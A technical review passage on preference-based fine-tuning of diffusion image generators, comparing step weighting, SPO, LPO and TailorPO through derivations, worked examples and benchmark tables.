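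The third step is weaker than it looks. It picks the extra term after seeing the labels, so the bound holds for a reward fitted to the collected trajectories, which need not be the reward that the raters had in mind. The resulting loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(C\sum_{k} w_k\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(\text{step }k\text{ of winner})}{p_{\text{ref}}(\text{step }k\text{ of winner})}-\log\frac{p_\theta(\text{step }k\text{ of loser})}{p_{\text{ref}}(\text{step }k\text{ of loser})}\right]\right),\qquad w_k=\frac{\gamma^k}{\sum_j\gamma^j}$$

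Setting $\gamma=1$ gives back DPO on whole trajectories, with equal weights for all steps. The method still uses a single label per pair and adds only the weights $\gamma^k$. It does not measure a reward at any step, despite the phrase "dense reward".

That curve can be steep. With 50 steps, the weights are as follows:

| Discount factor | Last step's weight, relative to the first | Share of the first ten steps | Share of the last ten steps |
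|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.99 | 61% | 24% | 16% |
| 0.95 | 8% | 43% | 5.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.6% | 65% | 1.0% |
| 0.8 | 0.002% | 89% | 0.01% |

These figures depend on the number of steps. If one applied a discount factor of 0.9 at each of 1,000 training timesteps instead of 50 sampling steps, the first 44 timesteps would have 99 per cent of the weight.

Evaluating all 50 steps for every update would take a lot of computation, so the program samples a few at random, with probabilities $w_k$. In the larger of the two experiments, it sampled only one. The average over steps is then effectively outside $\sigma$, as in Diffusion-DPO, so the update for each step depends only on that step's margin, and the discount affects only how often the step is sampled.

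### The 2024 experiments

Yang, Chen and Zhou fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on its own trajectories. They stored every noisy image instead of adding noise to finished ones, which took about twice as much memory as storing only the finished images. Automatic scorers provided the preferences by ranking five images for each prompt. The model and the scorers are now old, so the comparison between discount factors is more useful than the absolute scores.

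The first experiment trained on one prompt at a time: "A green colored rabbit.", "Four wolves in the park.", "A cat and a dog." and "A dog on the moon." For each prompt, the model produced 20,000 images in four rounds, and ImageReward ranked them. A discount of 0.9 led to higher ImageReward and aesthetic scores than no discount, and also beat DPOK, an earlier reinforcement learning method that trains on the reward directly. Discounting may have helped because it made the image take shape earlier. In the predicted final images, the shape of a rabbit was recognisable by the third to fifth step, when the other models still showed something closer to a mouse.

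The second experiment used more than 100,000 training prompts and 100,000 trajectories, with HPSv2 as the scorer. On 3,200 new prompts, the averages were:

| Model | HPSv2 | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 27.12 | 5.62 |
| Trained without discounting | 29.04 | 5.94 |
| Trained with a discount of 0.9 | 30.09 | 6.31 |

HPSv2 supplied the training preferences, so the first column mainly shows that the model learned to produce images that score well on HPSv2. Human judgments are better evidence. Twenty evaluators compared images for 200 of the prompts, considering prompt fidelity and quality together, and preferred the discounted model's images to the undiscounted model's 65.1 per cent of the time.

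The rise in the aesthetic score is a little surprising, since the discount reduces the weight on both the late steps and the middle ones, where style seems to settle. Yang, Chen and Zhou suggest that a model that produces the right shapes sooner has more steps left to refine the image. The rabbit images fit this explanation, but they come from a single prompt.

Making the discount steeper helps only up to a point. In the experiment with many prompts, a discount factor of 0.95 finished slightly ahead of 0.9. On the rabbit prompt, 0.8 learned fastest during the first fifth of training, then became unstable and ended below 0.9, though still above no discount. The likely reasons are overfitting at the early steps and too little training at the steps that draw detail.

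### Weak signals at early steps

Kang, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, applied discounting to Diffusion-DPO, using Pick-a-Pic labels and noised images. They first measured what a model had learned at each noise level by computing its implicit reward, which is how much lower the trained model's error is than the reference model's for a given image and step. They did this for 5,000 validation pairs in ten bands of timesteps. At early steps, the rewards were smaller and the winner's reward exceeded the loser's less often.

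Both papers use "early" to mean the start of generation, although they number the steps in opposite directions. Yang, Chen and Zhou count from pure noise, so $\gamma^t$ favours the start. Kang and colleagues count from the clean image, so the same expression, read literally, would favour the end. But they describe the early steps as forming semantic structure, and their reward scale is largest where there is most noise.

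They make two changes. The program samples early steps more often, with a discount of 0.9, and it multiplies the margin by

$$\lambda(t) = 1+\mathrm{norm}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathrm{SNR}(t)}}\right)$$

where $\mathrm{SNR}(t)=\bar\alpha_t/(1-\bar\alpha_t)$ and norm rescales the values over all timesteps. The scale falls from about 2 at the first step to about 1 at the last.

Sampling a step twice as often doubles its influence throughout training, whereas doubling the margin inside $\sigma$ doubles the gradient at first but also makes the loss flatten sooner. For an unscaled margin of 1.5, the gradient is proportional to $1-\sigma(1.5)=0.18$ without scaling and to $2\,(1-\sigma(3))=0.09$, half as much, with a scale of 2. As *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) points out, a weight inside the loss amounts to a different $\beta$ at each step, so a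 larger weight holds the model closer to the reference. Kang and colleagues saw this effect. Oversampling alone made the model drift sharply at early steps, and adding the reward scale reduced the drift.

Whether more training at these steps can help depends on why the signal is weak. Kang and colleagues' interpretation is that the model has learned too little there, which may be right. But when an image is almost all noise, the winner and loser look nearly alike, and even a perfect model could not reliably tell them apart. The rewards are also small because noise is easy to predict when the input contains little else. Both models therefore make small errors, and the difference between their errors is even smaller.

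### How much of the gain comes from the weighting

Kang et al. combine the weighting with what they call exploration. They replace the usually frozen reference model with the current model every few dozen updates, so that training keeps pushing the model further from where it started. Doing this without limit ruins the images, so they stop replacing the reference once it has moved a set distance from the original.

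The full method beats Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 67 to 70 per cent of comparisons, averaged over five automatic scorers, on each of three prompt sets. The 2025 version of the paper, Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), separates the components. The table gives the percentage of images that scored higher than the untuned model's:

| Training method | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | Average of five scorers |
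|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 64.4 | 61.0 | 69.4 |
| With oversampling only | 70.4 | 59.3 | 67.8 |
| With reference updates only | 76.5 | 63.7 | 76.8 |
| With reference updates and oversampling | 76.4 | 61.6 | 77.0 |
| With reference updates, oversampling and reward scale | 78.0 | 64.6 | 78.8 |

Updating the reference model accounts for about four fifths of the improvement in the average. Oversampling adds another 0.1 points and the reward scale another 1.9. Without reference updates, oversampling makes the average worse. The final paper shows the same result in raw scores. Timestep-aware training alone lowered PickScore from 21.36 to 21.10 and ImageReward from 0.32 to 0.16, and left the aesthetic score almost unchanged.

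Oversampling early steps lowered CLIPScore in both comparisons, though it raised the aesthetic score in the first. If early steps set the layout, extra training on them should mainly improve prompt fidelity. CLIPScore is a crude measure of that, but these results don't support the idea that weighting early steps makes images more faithful to the prompt.

Differences in the data may explain why discounting alone helped in 2024 and hurt here. Yang, Chen and Zhou's early noisy images led to the pictures that the scorer ranked, and the model kept generating new pictures. A Pick-a-Pic image with random noise added is much less closely connected to its label. Human labels are also less consistent than a scorer's. No experiment separates these explanations, but the contrast suggests that extra weight on early steps helps only when the training signal at those steps is informative.

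### Early, middle or late

Other papers also weight steps unequally, but they disagree on which steps matter most. *Self-Improving Diffusion Classifiers with Minority Preference Optimization* (2026) goes further than discounting and updates the model only at the first 40 per cent of steps, for much the same reasons. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025), which trains on a reward model's gradients, found that training only on late steps, the last quarter of noise levels, sharply increased reward hacking, where the score rises without the image getting better. This probably happened because the model exploited PickScore's bias toward smooth images.

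Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Alignment for Diffusion Model via Explicit Denoised Distribution Estimation*, object that discount curves are set by hand. They instead derive the weights from an estimate, made at each noisy image, of how likely the model is to end at the stored picture. Near pure noise, this estimate magnifies small differences between the trained and reference models so much that the loss flattens and the model learns little. Near the clean image, correction terms accumulated over the earlier steps have the same effect, so most of the learning happens in the middle steps.

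*SDPO* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for video models. At timesteps 500 to 600 out of 1,000, the probabilities of winners and losers separated clearly and steadily, while at both ends they were unstable or too close together. The paper is inconsistent about which end is early, since it describes early steps as nearly pure noise but also calls timesteps 0 to 100 early, though this doesn't affect the result for the middle. GradSPO, a later variant of step-by-step preference optimization, argues for more weight on late steps.

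### The cat and the dog again

Image A won with the better layout, even though one of the dog's legs merges into its body. Copying the label equally to every step gives the last ten of 50 steps 20 per cent of the weight, and training reinforces the merged leg there at full weight. A discount of 0.9 per step cuts that share to 1 per cent and raises the share of the first ten steps from 20 to 65 per cent. The model then learns mostly from A's layout, which is the part worth learning. But if the leg went wrong early, the discount makes training reinforce the mistake more strongly.

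A remains the winner even at the last step. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) notes in its derivation that a positive weight changes the size of the preference signal at a step but never its sign. Discounting can weaken the effect of a wrong label, but the model still learns nothing from B's cleaner detail. The late steps aren't unaffected by the early ones either, since one network handles all the steps and updates made for early steps also change how it draws detail.

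The discount also applies the same curve to every pair. Suppose another user sees two images with equally good layouts and picks the one with cleaner limbs. The useful training signal is now in the late steps, but the discount leaves them 1 per cent of the weight. *ReCAST* (Chen, Ban and colleagues, 2026) later gives each reward its own schedule, but a discount on a holistic label cannot distinguish this pair from the earlier one.

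## Step-by-step preference optimization: judging noisy images at each step

A discount changes how much a copied label counts at a step, but not which image is preferred there. Step-by-step preference optimization (SPO) makes a separate comparison at each step. Liang and colleagues developed it to make images more attractive without collecting labels for aesthetics alone, which would be expensive. Partway through generation, the program tries several versions of the next step, and a second model picks the best and the worst.

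### The algorithm

SPO's training of the image generator uses prompts but no stored images. Liang and colleagues took 4,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic and a sampler with 20 random denoising steps. For each prompt, the program does the following:

1. Generate as usual from pure noise down to timestep 750 of 1,000. Before that, the images are too noisy to compare.
2. From the current noisy image $x_t$, draw four candidates for the next one, $x_{t-1}$. The candidates differ only in the fresh noise that the sampler adds.
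3. Score each candidate with the step-aware preference model, which takes account of the timestep and the prompt.
4. Train the generator with the highest-scoring candidate as winner and the lowest-scoring one as loser.
5. Choose one of the four at random as the new current image, and return to step 2.

The loss at each step is the same as D3PO's, except that the winner and loser start from the same $x_t$. The normalising constant therefore cancels at every step, which closes the gap in D3PO's derivation.

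The shared start also simplifies the per-step margin. With $\mu_\theta$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ for the centres of the two models' Gaussian steps, and $\sigma_t$ for the spread that they share, it becomes

$$m_t=\frac{\beta}{\sigma_t^2}\,\big(x^w_{t-1}-x^l_{t-1}\big)\cdot\big(\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Training therefore shifts the centre of the step in the direction from the loser to the winner. Anything the two candidates share cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

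Choosing a candidate at random in step 5 works better than always continuing from the best one. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, random choice raised the model's aesthetic score from 5.37 before training to 5.89. Always continuing from the best candidate lowered it to 3.96, and always continuing from the worst gave 5.34. Liang and colleagues explain that a fixed choice keeps the network from learning on varied trajectories. The trained model also takes ordinary random steps when it generates images, so always following the best candidate trains it on noisy images that rarely occur during generation.

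For SDXL, the four candidates were almost identical after one step, so Liang and colleagues ran each one for four steps before comparing them. The number of steps had little effect on the aesthetic score, which stayed between 6.27 and 6.42 for one to six steps. With a long enough run, the candidates would also differ in layout, and the method would go back to comparing whole trajectories.

### How an overall label can reward detail

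Four candidates drawn from one noisy image share the layout already in that image. If the cat is on top of the dog in $x_t$, it is on top of the dog in all four. The candidates can differ only in what the noise still hides, which is mostly detail at the steps where SPO trains.

Suppose the judge's score is twice the quality of the layout plus the quality of the detail. Image A, with the merged leg, gets 3 for layout and 1 for detail, for a total of 7. Image B gets 1 and 3, for a total of 5, so A wins, in agreement with the holistic label. SPO then draws four candidates from a noisy version of A. All four get 3 for layout and between 1 and 2 for detail. The best candidate scores near 8 and has the leg most clearly separated from the dog. At this step, SPO trains against the merged leg, whereas Diffusion-DPO would have reinforced it.

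This works only if the judge has learned that cleaner detail is better when all else is equal. Detail must have influenced enough of the choices between similar images in its training data, but the pairs don't need aesthetic labels. Liang and colleagues show pairs that their judge selected during training, and the preferred images have fewer artifacts or finer detail.

There is also some indirect evidence. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of only 0.07 between the gap in PickScore and the gap in aesthetic score across Pick-a-Pic image pairs. Yet training with SPO's judge, a fine-tuned PickScore, raises the aesthetic score a lot. We would expect this if layout and content far outweigh aesthetics when PickScore compares two unrelated images, and aesthetics affects the comparison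 more once layout and content are held fixed.

### The judge learns from copied labels

Liang and colleagues build the step-aware preference model from PickScore. They take a labelled pair from Pick-a-Pic, draw a random timestep, add the same noise to both images, and train the model to choose the image originally labelled as preferred. Because PickScore was trained on clean images, the new model takes the predicted final image as input instead of the noisy one. New layers feed the timestep into every block of the image encoder. These layers have no effect at first, so the model's initial output is exactly PickScore's.

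SPO still copies the holistic label to every noise level, but it uses the copies to train the judge rather than the generator, which makes them less harmful. At a late step, Diffusion-DPO uses the label "A beats B" to train the generator toward A's detail, even though B's detail is better. SPO's judge scores the whole image at every step. A's better layout is still visible when both images are lightly noised, so "A beats B" is still a correct overall judgement.

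The copied label misleads the judge when noise hides the reason one image won. Zhang and colleagues describe a winner with better detail but a weaker match to the prompt. Heavy noise wipes out the detail and leaves the layout, so the noisy loser may well be the better image, and the judge learns to prefer the worse one. In Pick-a-Pic, they found that nearly half of the winners had a lower aesthetic score than the loser, around 40 per cent had a lower CLIPScore, and over 70 per cent were lower on at least one of these measures.

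Conflicting pairs may be very common, but the 70 per cent figure doesn't show that people would see a conflict in most pairs. If two scorers disagreed with the label 50 and 40 per cent of the time, independently of each other, at least one of them would disagree in $1-0.5\times0.6=70$ per cent of pairs. Much of this disagreement could be error in the scorers, and the aesthetic predictor agrees with Pick-a-Pic labels hardly more often than chance.

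Another weakness is that the judge is trained on finished images with noise added, but is used to score candidates from the middle of a real denoising run. Kim and colleagues argue that it may misjudge these candidates as a result, and that it favours fine detail over layout.

Even so, training the judge on noised pairs works much better than using the original judge. With plain PickScore as judge, Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached an aesthetic score of only 5.41, compared with 5.89 for the step-aware judge and 5.68 for a version without the timestep. Training with plain PickScore even lowered the PickScore of the finished images, from 20.53 to 20.28, so using a judge of clean images on noisy ones can reduce the score that training is meant to raise. TailorPO and Stepwise-Flow-GRPO later avoided training a new judge by scoring each step on the image it leads to.

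### Better-looking images, but little gain in prompt fidelity

Liang and colleagues report these scores for SDXL:

| Model | Aesthetic score | PickScore | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 5.950 | 21.95 | 0.538 | 53.43 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 6.015 | 22.64 | 0.944 | 59.58 |
| SPO | 6.364 | 23.06 | 1.080 | 55.20 |

SPO raised the aesthetic score by 0.41, about six times as much as Diffusion-DPO. PickScore is a biased measure here because SPO's judge started out as PickScore. The aesthetic predictor is fairer because it is held out, meaning it was not used in training or in choosing the data.

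On GenEval, which measures prompt fidelity, the order is reversed. Diffusion-DPO gained 6.2 points and SPO gained 1.8. The difference is largest when the prompt asks for several things at once. For prompts with two objects, the score rose from 71 to 81 with Diffusion-DPO and to 73 with SPO. For prompts that give each object its own colour, it rose from 18 to 30 with Diffusion-DPO and to 20 with SPO. Zhang and colleagues later retested the published models and found the same pattern on SDXL. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, SPO lowered the GenEval score from 42.6 to 40.5. Zhang and colleagues also found that some of SPO's images had so much detail that they looked cluttered.

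In a study with ten people and 300 pairs of images, SPO did better on visual appeal than on overall preference. In one comparison, it won 58.3 per cent of cases on visual appeal and 52.8 per cent on overall preference. On prompt fidelity, it was level with Diffusion-DPO or slightly ahead. Liang and colleagues accept GenEval's results over their own raters' judgments and list the small effect on prompt fidelity as a limitation. This limitation follows from the design, because if all four candidates put the cat next to the dog instead of on top of it, the best of them still has the wrong layout.

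Other tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 varied the timesteps used in training and the candidates. Extending training to all timesteps, including those above 750, lowered the aesthetic score to 5.11, below the untuned model's 5.37. When training used only a quarter of the timesteps, 500 to 750 gave the highest score, 5.58, which agrees with the evidence that style settles in the middle steps. The last quarter had little effect alone, but adding it to the middle half raised the score from 5.58 to 5.89.

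The number of candidates had no consistent effect. Four gave the best aesthetic score, and eight gave the best ImageReward. Comparing two random candidates instead of the best and worst of four lowered the aesthetic score by only 0.09 points. SPO seems to depend much more on where the candidates come from than on how the program picks among them.

Training SPO took 80 GPU hours for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 234 for SDXL, with about half of the SDXL total spent on training the judge. Liang and colleagues give Diffusion-DPO's training time as 384 and 4,800 GPU hours for the same two models, while Zhang and colleagues give it as 240 and 2,560. SPO takes much less training time by either count. Liang and colleagues think it learns faster because its pairs isolate the details that matter.

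Liang and colleagues list SPO's need for random steps as another limitation. Without fresh noise, all four candidates would be the same image. The usual sampler for flow-matching models adds no noise, so SPO does not work with it unless modified.

### The diffusion model as its own judge

SPO's judge is weakest at early steps, where the predicted final image is blurry and unlike the images PickScore was trained on. It is also slow, because every candidate needs another pass through the diffusion model to predict the final image, and then a decoder to turn that prediction into pixels. Zhang and colleagues point out that a diffusion model is already pretrained on noisy images at every timestep, in the compressed encoding and with the prompt as input. They therefore turn a copy of it into the judge, which they call the Latent Reward Model (LRM).

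The judge runs one noisy image through the network and averages the internal activity of several layers over the whole image. Its score is the similarity between the resulting summary and an encoding of the prompt. Because this summary is only loosely tied to the prompt, Zhang and colleagues run the network a second time without the prompt and exaggerate the difference:

$$V=V_{\text{prompt}}+6.5\,\big(V_{\text{prompt}}-V_{\text{no prompt}}\big)$$

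where $V$ is the activity of the network's middle layers. This raised the GenEval score of the trained generator from 46.6 to 48.4 and cost 0.1 points of aesthetic score.

LRM learns from Pick-a-Pic pairs with noise added and the label kept, as SPO's judge does. To reduce the number of wrong labels, Zhang and colleagues first filter the pairs. The winner must be at least as good as the loser on CLIPScore and on VQAScore, another automatic measure of prompt fidelity. They tried three rules for the aesthetic score, with these results on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

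| How far the winner may trail on aesthetic score | Pairs left | Aesthetic score after training | GenEval after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter at all | 511,840 | 5.772 | 45.66 |
| Not at all | 101,573 | 6.390 | 45.77 |
| By up to 0.5 | 168,539 | 5.945 | 48.39 |
| By up to 1 | 201,885 | 5.750 | 48.62 |

With the strictest rule, the judge scored images on their looks and gave too little weight to the prompt, even though this rule should give the cleanest labels. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose the middle rule. The table also shows how much the filter affects the final model's qualities. Because the aesthetic score was used to help choose the data, it is no longer a held-out metric for this method, but GenEval still is.

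Latent Preference Optimization (LPO) then trains the generator with SPO's loss, using LRM as the judge. It draws four candidates at each step and keeps the best and worst only if their scores are far enough apart. To check this, LPO converts the two scores into probabilities that sum to one. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the gap between them must reach a threshold that ranges from 0.35 to 0.5, where a gap of 0.5 means probabilities of 75 and 25 per cent. The threshold is lower at late steps, because the sampler adds less noise there and the candidates are more alike.

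Zhang and colleagues tested all the methods with the same code and 20 sampling steps:

| Method | SD 1.5: aesthetic | SD 1.5: GenEval | SD 1.5: GPU hours | SDXL: aesthetic | SDXL: GenEval | SDXL: GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 5.468 | 42.56 | – | 5.920 | 49.40 | – |
| Diffusion-DPO | 5.595 | 43.79 | 240 | 5.939 | 57.78 | 2,560 |
| SPO | 5.927 | 40.46 | 80 | 6.343 | 50.52 | 234 |
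| LPO | 5.945 | 48.39 | 23 | 6.360 | 59.27 | 92 |

LPO matches SPO in visual appeal and beats Diffusion-DPO in prompt fidelity for both models. The reported speed-up on SDXL is 2.5 times over SPO and 28 times over Diffusion-DPO. Without the filter, LPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 still scored 45.7 on GenEval, well above SPO, but its aesthetic score of 5.77 was lower than SPO's. So the new judge accounts for much of the gain in prompt fidelity, and the filter for the rest. In a study with five expert raters and 200 prompts, LPO beat both other methods on overall preference, visual appeal and prompt fidelity, though its lead on fidelity was modest.

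### Early steps become useful

LPO trains at every step, including those that SPO has to skip. Zhang and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one band of timesteps at a time:

| Timesteps used | Aesthetic score | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| 0–200 (latest steps) | 5.434 | 40.11 |
| 250–450 | 5.527 | 43.00 |
| 500–700 | 5.742 | 44.44 |
| 750–950 (earliest steps) | 5.853 | 48.28 |
| All | 5.945 | 48.39 |

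Training on the earliest steps alone gives LPO nearly all of its gain in GenEval and most of its gain in aesthetic score. SPO's training at these steps made the model worse, so the problem was evidently SPO's judge and not the comparison of candidates. The layout is barely fixed in the noisy image this early, so fresh noise can still give the four candidates different layouts. The comparison then covers layout as well as detail, which is probably why LPO improves prompt fidelity and SPO barely does.

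In the example of the cat and the dog, an early comparison can favour a candidate in which the cat is forming on the dog's back, and a later one can favour a candidate with a separate leg. Each step has its own preferred candidate, without anyone having to label layout and detail separately.

LRM is less accurate than PickScore on finished images. The version built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 predicted 65.5 per cent of Pick-a-Pic choices and the SDXL version 67.4 per cent, against 71.9 per cent for PickScore. Its advantage is that it can score noisy images and uses their noise level to do so. When Zhang and colleagues set its timestep input to 0 for every image, the GenEval score fell sharply to 32.2.

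The judge must also use the same compressed encoding as the generator. The judge built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 2.1, which shares its encoding, from 48.6 to 56.0, but lowered that of SDXL, which uses a different one, from 49.4 to 40.9.

Zhang and colleagues also got around SPO's problem with flow matching by rewriting Stable Diffusion 3's sampler to add fresh noise at each step. With a judge built from the same model, LPO raised the aesthetic score from 5.74 to 5.99 and GenEval from 67.3 to 68.6. However, the score on the part of GenEval that tests whether each object has the right colour fell from 58.8 to 54.8. The gains are smaller than on the older models, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the training images, which come from generators weaker than Stable Diffusion 3.

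### Making the judge less certain when noise is high

LRM's training loss treats a label with the same confidence at every timestep, even where the noise has buried most of the evidence. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, keep the copied label but let the confidence fall. Their judge, DiNa-LRM, is also a diffusion model. They replace the Bradley–Terry model with Thurstone's, which assumes that people perceive the quality of each image with some random error, and they make this error grow with the noise:

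$$P(x^w_t\succ x^l_t)=\Phi\left(\frac{r(x^w_t,t,c)-r(x^l_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{2\,s^2(t)}}\right),\qquad s^2(t)=2\,\sigma^2(t)+0.01$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the scaled gap into a probability, and $\sigma(t)$ is the noise level, from 0 for a clean image to 1 for pure noise. If the judge scores the winner 0.2 higher than the loser, the winner's chance of winning is 92 per cent for clean images, 58 per cent at a noise level of 0.5, and 54 per cent at pure noise.

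This protects the judge from strong updates based on images that no one could tell apart, but it helps less with conflicting pairs. If the winner has better detail but a worse layout, and heavy noise hides the detail, the correct label at that noise level is reversed. DiNa-LRM still trains towards the original label, though more weakly. Liu and colleagues built DiNa-LRM mainly to score finished images, and they report that it substantially outperforms earlier diffusion-based judges, including LRM, at this task.

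In *Consistent Noisy Latent Rewards for Trajectory Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, Xian, He and colleagues (2026) found that the ranking of two trajectories can depend on the timestep at which the judge scores them. Their method scores each trajectory at several timesteps and uses disagreements between timesteps to avoid picking the wrong one. SPO and LPO don't need a single ranking for the whole trajectory, but they rely on one score for each candidate at each step, with nothing to check it against.

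### GradSPO: noisy gradients and neglected late steps

Tee, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A Gradient Guidance Perspective on Stepwise Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models*, study SPO's update instead of its judge. They interpret SPO as a form of gradient guidance that moves each denoising step in the direction that increases the reward. They find that SPO gives late steps too little weight and that its estimates of this direction are very noisy.

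In the formula for the margin, SPO's estimate of the best direction is the difference between the winning and losing candidates, which is entirely random noise that the judge has ranked. An encoded image in Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16,384 numbers. Suppose the judge's score rises along a single direction in this space. The best and worst of four random candidates then differ by about 2 standard deviations along that direction, on average. They also differ at random in every other direction, so the total length of the difference is about 181 standard deviations, and only around 1 per cent of that lies along the direction that raises the score. Any one update is therefore mostly noise, but SPO still learns because the noise cancels out over many pairs.

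GradSPO, the proposed replacement, simplifies the loss and adds a noise-reduction step that accounts for the variance of the estimates. Tee and colleagues report that, in tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, it substantially outperforms the leading baselines in human preference and improves aesthetics and prompt fidelity.

SPO and LPO use different judges, which may explain why putting more weight on late steps seems to conflict with LPO's results, where the latest steps helped least and training on them alone made the model slightly worse. SPO's judge works best on nearly clean images and is never given images from the earliest quarter of the process, so the late steps may provide more of its usable signal. The improvement in prompt fidelity is harder to attribute to the weighting, because the layout is settled long before the late steps. Cleaner gradients at the middle steps are a more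 likely cause.

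## TailorPO and Stepwise-Flow-GRPO: scoring a step by the image it leads to

SPO and LPO both train a new model to score noisy images, using labels copied from whole images. TailorPO avoids this training by estimating which picture a noisy image is turning into and scoring that picture with an ordinary reward model. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking*, where they also gave two arguments for why copying one label to every step works badly.

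### What an unfinished image is worth

The sampler adds fresh noise at each step, so a noisy image partway through generation could still become many different pictures. Ren and colleagues treat denoising as a series of decisions in which the only reward comes at the end. A noisy image $x_t$ is then worth the average reward of everything it could become:

$$Q(c,x_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(c,x_0)\mid c,\,x_t\big]$$

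The average is over all finished images $x_0$ that the model could make from $x_t$ for the prompt $c$. Copying the label of one finished image replaces this average with a single sample.

Suppose a strong noisy image becomes a good picture 60 per cent of the time and a weak one 40 per cent of the time. If the model finishes each once, the strong one wins in $0.6\times0.6=36$ per cent of cases, the weak one wins in $0.4\times0.4=16$ per cent, and the remaining 48 per cent are ties. The weak one therefore wins $16/52$, or about 31 per cent, of the pairs without a tie, and in those cases the label copied from the finished images is wrong at this step. Ren and colleagues show real pairs in which the order flips between an intermediate step and the finished image, but they don't report how often this happens.

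The label in this example is still right 69 per cent of the time, so with enough pairs the errors average out and training moves in the right direction, though it needs more data. Finishing each noisy image 100 times would bring the error rate below 1 per cent, but doing that at every step of training would take too much computation.

### Comparing steps that start from different images

Ren and colleagues' other argument concerns D3PO's loss, which compares a step in the winner's run with the same step in the loser's. By then, the two runs have usually reached different noisy images. With $\mu_\theta(x_t)$ again for the centre of the model's Gaussian step, write $J_w$ and $J_l$ for the derivatives of the winner's and loser's centres with respect to the network's weights. Up to a positive factor, an update moves the weights in the direction

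$$J_w^{\top}\big(x^w_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x^w_t)\big)-J_l^{\top}\big(x^l_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x^l_t)\big)$$

Now assume that $J_w\approx J_l$, so that a change in the weights shifts both centres in the same way. With $J$ for the common value, the direction becomes

$$J^{\top}\Big[\big(x^w_{t-1}-x^l_{t-1}\big)+\big(\mu_\theta(x^l_t)-\mu_\theta(x^w_t)\big)\Big]$$

The difference between the two samples points from the loser to the winner, but the difference between the two centres points towards the loser. Ren and colleagues conclude that this mismatch can seriously weaken training and even make the loser more probable.

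For example, suppose that a single number describes each noisy image and that higher is better. The winner's run has its centre at 10 and its sample at 9.8, while the loser's has its centre at 7 and its sample at 7.5. The winner's sample is higher by 2.3 and its centre is higher by 3, which gives 2.3 − 3 = −0.7. The update therefore lowers both centres, even though the winner had the higher centre and the higher sample.

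The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show that updates consistently favour the loser. Each sample is its centre plus fresh noise, here −0.2 for the winner and +0.5 for the loser. The centres cancel, leaving the difference in noise, −0.7. If the two noise values had been swapped, the update would have been +0.7. The extra term only removes the lead the winner already had from earlier steps. This holds as long as the images come from the current model, as they do at the start of each round in D3PO. The problem is instead that the label depends mostly on other steps, so it carries little information about the noise drawn at this one.

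### Two candidates from one noisy image

TailorPO avoids both problems by making the comparison within a single step:

1. From the current noisy image $x_t$, draw two candidates for $x_{t-1}$.
2. Compute the predicted final image for each candidate and score it with an ordinary reward model.
3. Train the generator with D3PO's loss, with the higher-scoring candidate as winner and both candidates starting from $x_t$.
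4. Continue from the winner.

TailorPO, like SPO, compares two candidates that share a starting point, so the centres cancel and the update points from the loser to the winner. It doesn't need the specially trained judge that SPO uses.

Continuing from the winner is surprising, because SPO's results collapsed when it always continued from the best of its four candidates. TailorPO chooses between only two candidates and trains at only five of the 20 steps, so its runs probably stay closer to ordinary generation.

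At late steps, the two candidates are nearly the same image, so there is little to learn from comparing them. A variant, TailorPO-G, widens the gap between them by nudging the winner in the direction that raises its estimated reward. It keeps the nudged version only if it scores higher, which happened in 83 per cent of cases at the first step and at least 97 per cent at the later ones. Nudging requires a differentiable reward model, which rules out rewards such as compressed file size.

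### The reward of an average image

Step 2 rests on an approximation:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(c,x_0)\mid c,x_t\big]\;\approx\;r\big(c,\hat{x}_0(x_t)\big)$$

The left side is the average reward of the possible pictures. The right side is the reward of the average picture, since the predicted final image approximates an average over everything $x_t$ could become. The two can be very different. If a cat could still end up on the left or the right of the image, and either picture would score 8, then the expected reward is 8, but the average picture has two half-transparent cats and might score 3. For other rewards, the right side can be too high. A blurred image compresses very well, so scoring the predicted image at early steps will overestimate a reward for small files.

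Ren and colleagues checked the approximation on Stable Diffusion 1.5. At each of four steps they took 100 noisy images, finished each one 100 times, and compared the average reward with the estimate. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true value, before any fine-tuning:

| Steps remaining, out of 20 | Aesthetic score | Compressibility |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5.5% | 22.6% |
| 8 | 3.8% | 12.6% |
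| 4 | 1.3% | 3.9% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.7% |

The estimates are good at late steps and get worse towards the start. TailorPO also trains with 20 and 16 steps remaining, where the errors are probably largest, but the test did not include those steps. Training can also increase the error. After 40,000 training samples, the error in the aesthetic score with 12 steps remaining had grown to 13.3 per cent.

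Ren and colleagues reply that TailorPO needs only the order of the two candidates, not their exact scores. That helps, because candidates from the same noisy image are blurred similarly, so much of the error should cancel. But an error of 5.5 per cent is about 0.3 points of aesthetic score, and the scores of two such similar candidates may well differ by less than that. Ren and colleagues measured the error in the scores but not how often the order was wrong.

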